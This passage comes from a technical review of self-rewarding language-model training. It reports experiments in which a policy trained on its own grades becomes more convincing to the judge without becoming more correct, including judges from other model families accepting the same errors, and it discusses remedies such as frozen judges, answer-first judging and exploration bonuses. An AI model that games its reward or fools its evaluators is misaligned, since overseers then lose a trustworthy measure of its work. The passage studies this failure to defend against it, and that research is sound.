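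The third premise is that developers no longer have a fixed standard for detecting drift. With a frozen reward model, a developer can score answers from the start and end of training on the same scale. If a self-judging policy's average grade rises from 3.5 to 4.2, its answers may have improved or its grading may have become more lenient.

The first premise does not settle whether the judge gets better or worse, and the third applies only to the training signal, so a developer can still hold out human rankings or answer keys as a fixed test. The second premise is therefore the most serious, because a fixed test can reveal a shared error but does not stop training from reinforcing it.

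### Whether the judge improves with the policy

Yuan and colleagues' main reply to such concerns is that the judge can improve during training, whereas a frozen judge cannot. Their policy's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7% over two rounds, although neither round added new grading examples. They suggest that grading improved because it is a form of instruction following.

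The three-point gain is small compared with the gain from human data. Fine-tuning on the initial grading examples, which the researchers had filtered by agreement with human rankings, had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance could explain part of the later gain. People wrote the test answers, so accuracy on them doesn't show how well the policy judged its own answers, which were becoming much longer.

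### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-judging on grade-school math problems, where an answer key could show the judge's mistakes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training problem and judged whether each was correct. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Training did not use the answer key.

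The judge's approval rate on test problems rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Five rounds of training gave much the same result, with approval near 90% and no clear change in accuracy. The judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones collapsed. It accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, only about 6 percentage points below its acceptance rate for correct ones.

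A control run shows that the reward caused the problem. When Zhou kept the same algorithm and data but used the answer key to choose the preference pairs, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's excess approval barely changed.

Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length before it answered. This matters because the gap between approval and accuracy is

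(1 − a) · f − a · m

where a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. With 20% accuracy, a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers and all correct ones overstates accuracy by 72 points. When Zhou allowed the model to reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points, even though the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy usually gets wrong.

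The effect also varied between models and runs. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and approval did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that judged its own answers more strictly. Zhou also cites a 2025 study by Simonds and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from a model's own rewards improved performance without reference answers.

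### Whether a frozen or outside judge would help

Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge prevents training from changing the judge, but wrong answers can still become more convincing to it. When Zhou used the frozen starting model to score wrong answers from before and after training, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so judge drift was not needed to explain the failure.

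Judges from other model families often accepted the same errors, though none of these judges had been used in training. The table gives the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

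The Llama judge changed least, so an outside judge can limit the damage. But when Zhou trained the Qwen policy on the Llama judge's verdicts, approval still exceeded accuracy by 40 points. Training on the joint verdict of all three families raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge left out of training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

An experiment without training supports the same conclusion. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou selected the programs that the same model judged to be correct. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's approval and the share of selected programs that passed their tests grew from 20 to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection by a flawed judge was therefore enough to widen the gap.

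These results suggest that freezing the judge is not a complete remedy, but they don't show that it is useless. Zhou's training run with the Llama judge also changed the model family, so it cannot isolate the effect of freezing. A direct test would train two policies in the same way, except that one would use an updating judge and the other a frozen copy of it.

Frozen judges can work well if they start out accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted two judges using answers from four other models, froze them, and tested them on 25,600 answers per run from a policy in training. The better judge's estimated chance that an answer was correct was off from the true rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the other. The better judge also ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 96% of the time. It probably left the policy fewer errors to exploit than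 Zhou's judge, which accepted most wrong answers from the start.

A developer can also improve the judge between training runs, fixing known faults, and freeze it during each run so that the standard stays stable. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward against counterexamples before use, checks each repair against earlier cases, and keeps the resulting reward fixed during use.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used a fixed DPO policy and its reference model to choose training pairs for a different model, so the model being trained could not influence the scores, as it can in DICE. They kept the dataset's original labels and selected the pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins. Training on the selected 10% beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

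### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most successful remedy kept the same model as judge but made it write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the solution but not required to commit to an answer first, it still accepted 72%.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how many wrong answers it can accept. The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems when it could reason freely, so the limit was about 7%.

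Zhou then used this approach as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds in three runs. The new reward prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the task. Here the judge had an unusually large advantage because it could reason at length and the policy could not. In the coding test, having the judge answer first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap widened from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it does not carry over directly to essays or advice.

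### Rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself

Some methods drop the grading step and reward answers that the policy already tends to give. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a version whose reward is the answer's log-probability under the current policy. Each round trains the policy to shift its log-probabilities in proportion to this reward. If the fit is exact and the constant of proportionality is 1, the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to sum to 1.

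Suppose a policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. After one round of training the split is 69% to 31%, after two it is 84% to 16%, and after three it is 96% to 4%. The answer that starts out more common always becomes more common. This helps if the policy is usually right but inconsistent. If the more common answer is wrong, however, the policy becomes almost certain to give it.

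Self-consistency training rewards an answer for matching the policy's other answers to the same question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. In runs that collapsed, the model mostly settled on the same letter for every question. A policy that always picks one letter is perfectly consistent, but should get only about a tenth of the questions right if the correct letters are evenly spread.

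An exploration bonus, which encourages varied answers, could prevent this. In a comparison across group sizes, every run collapsed at the lower of two bonus levels and none collapsed at the higher. When the researchers slowly raised the bonus for a model that had already collapsed, the model began to vary its answers again at a coefficient of about 0.24, close to the theoretical threshold. This was a small test with one-letter answers, so the threshold may not apply to longer ones. The bonus only keeps answers varied, and the policy still needs outside evidence to learn which is correct.
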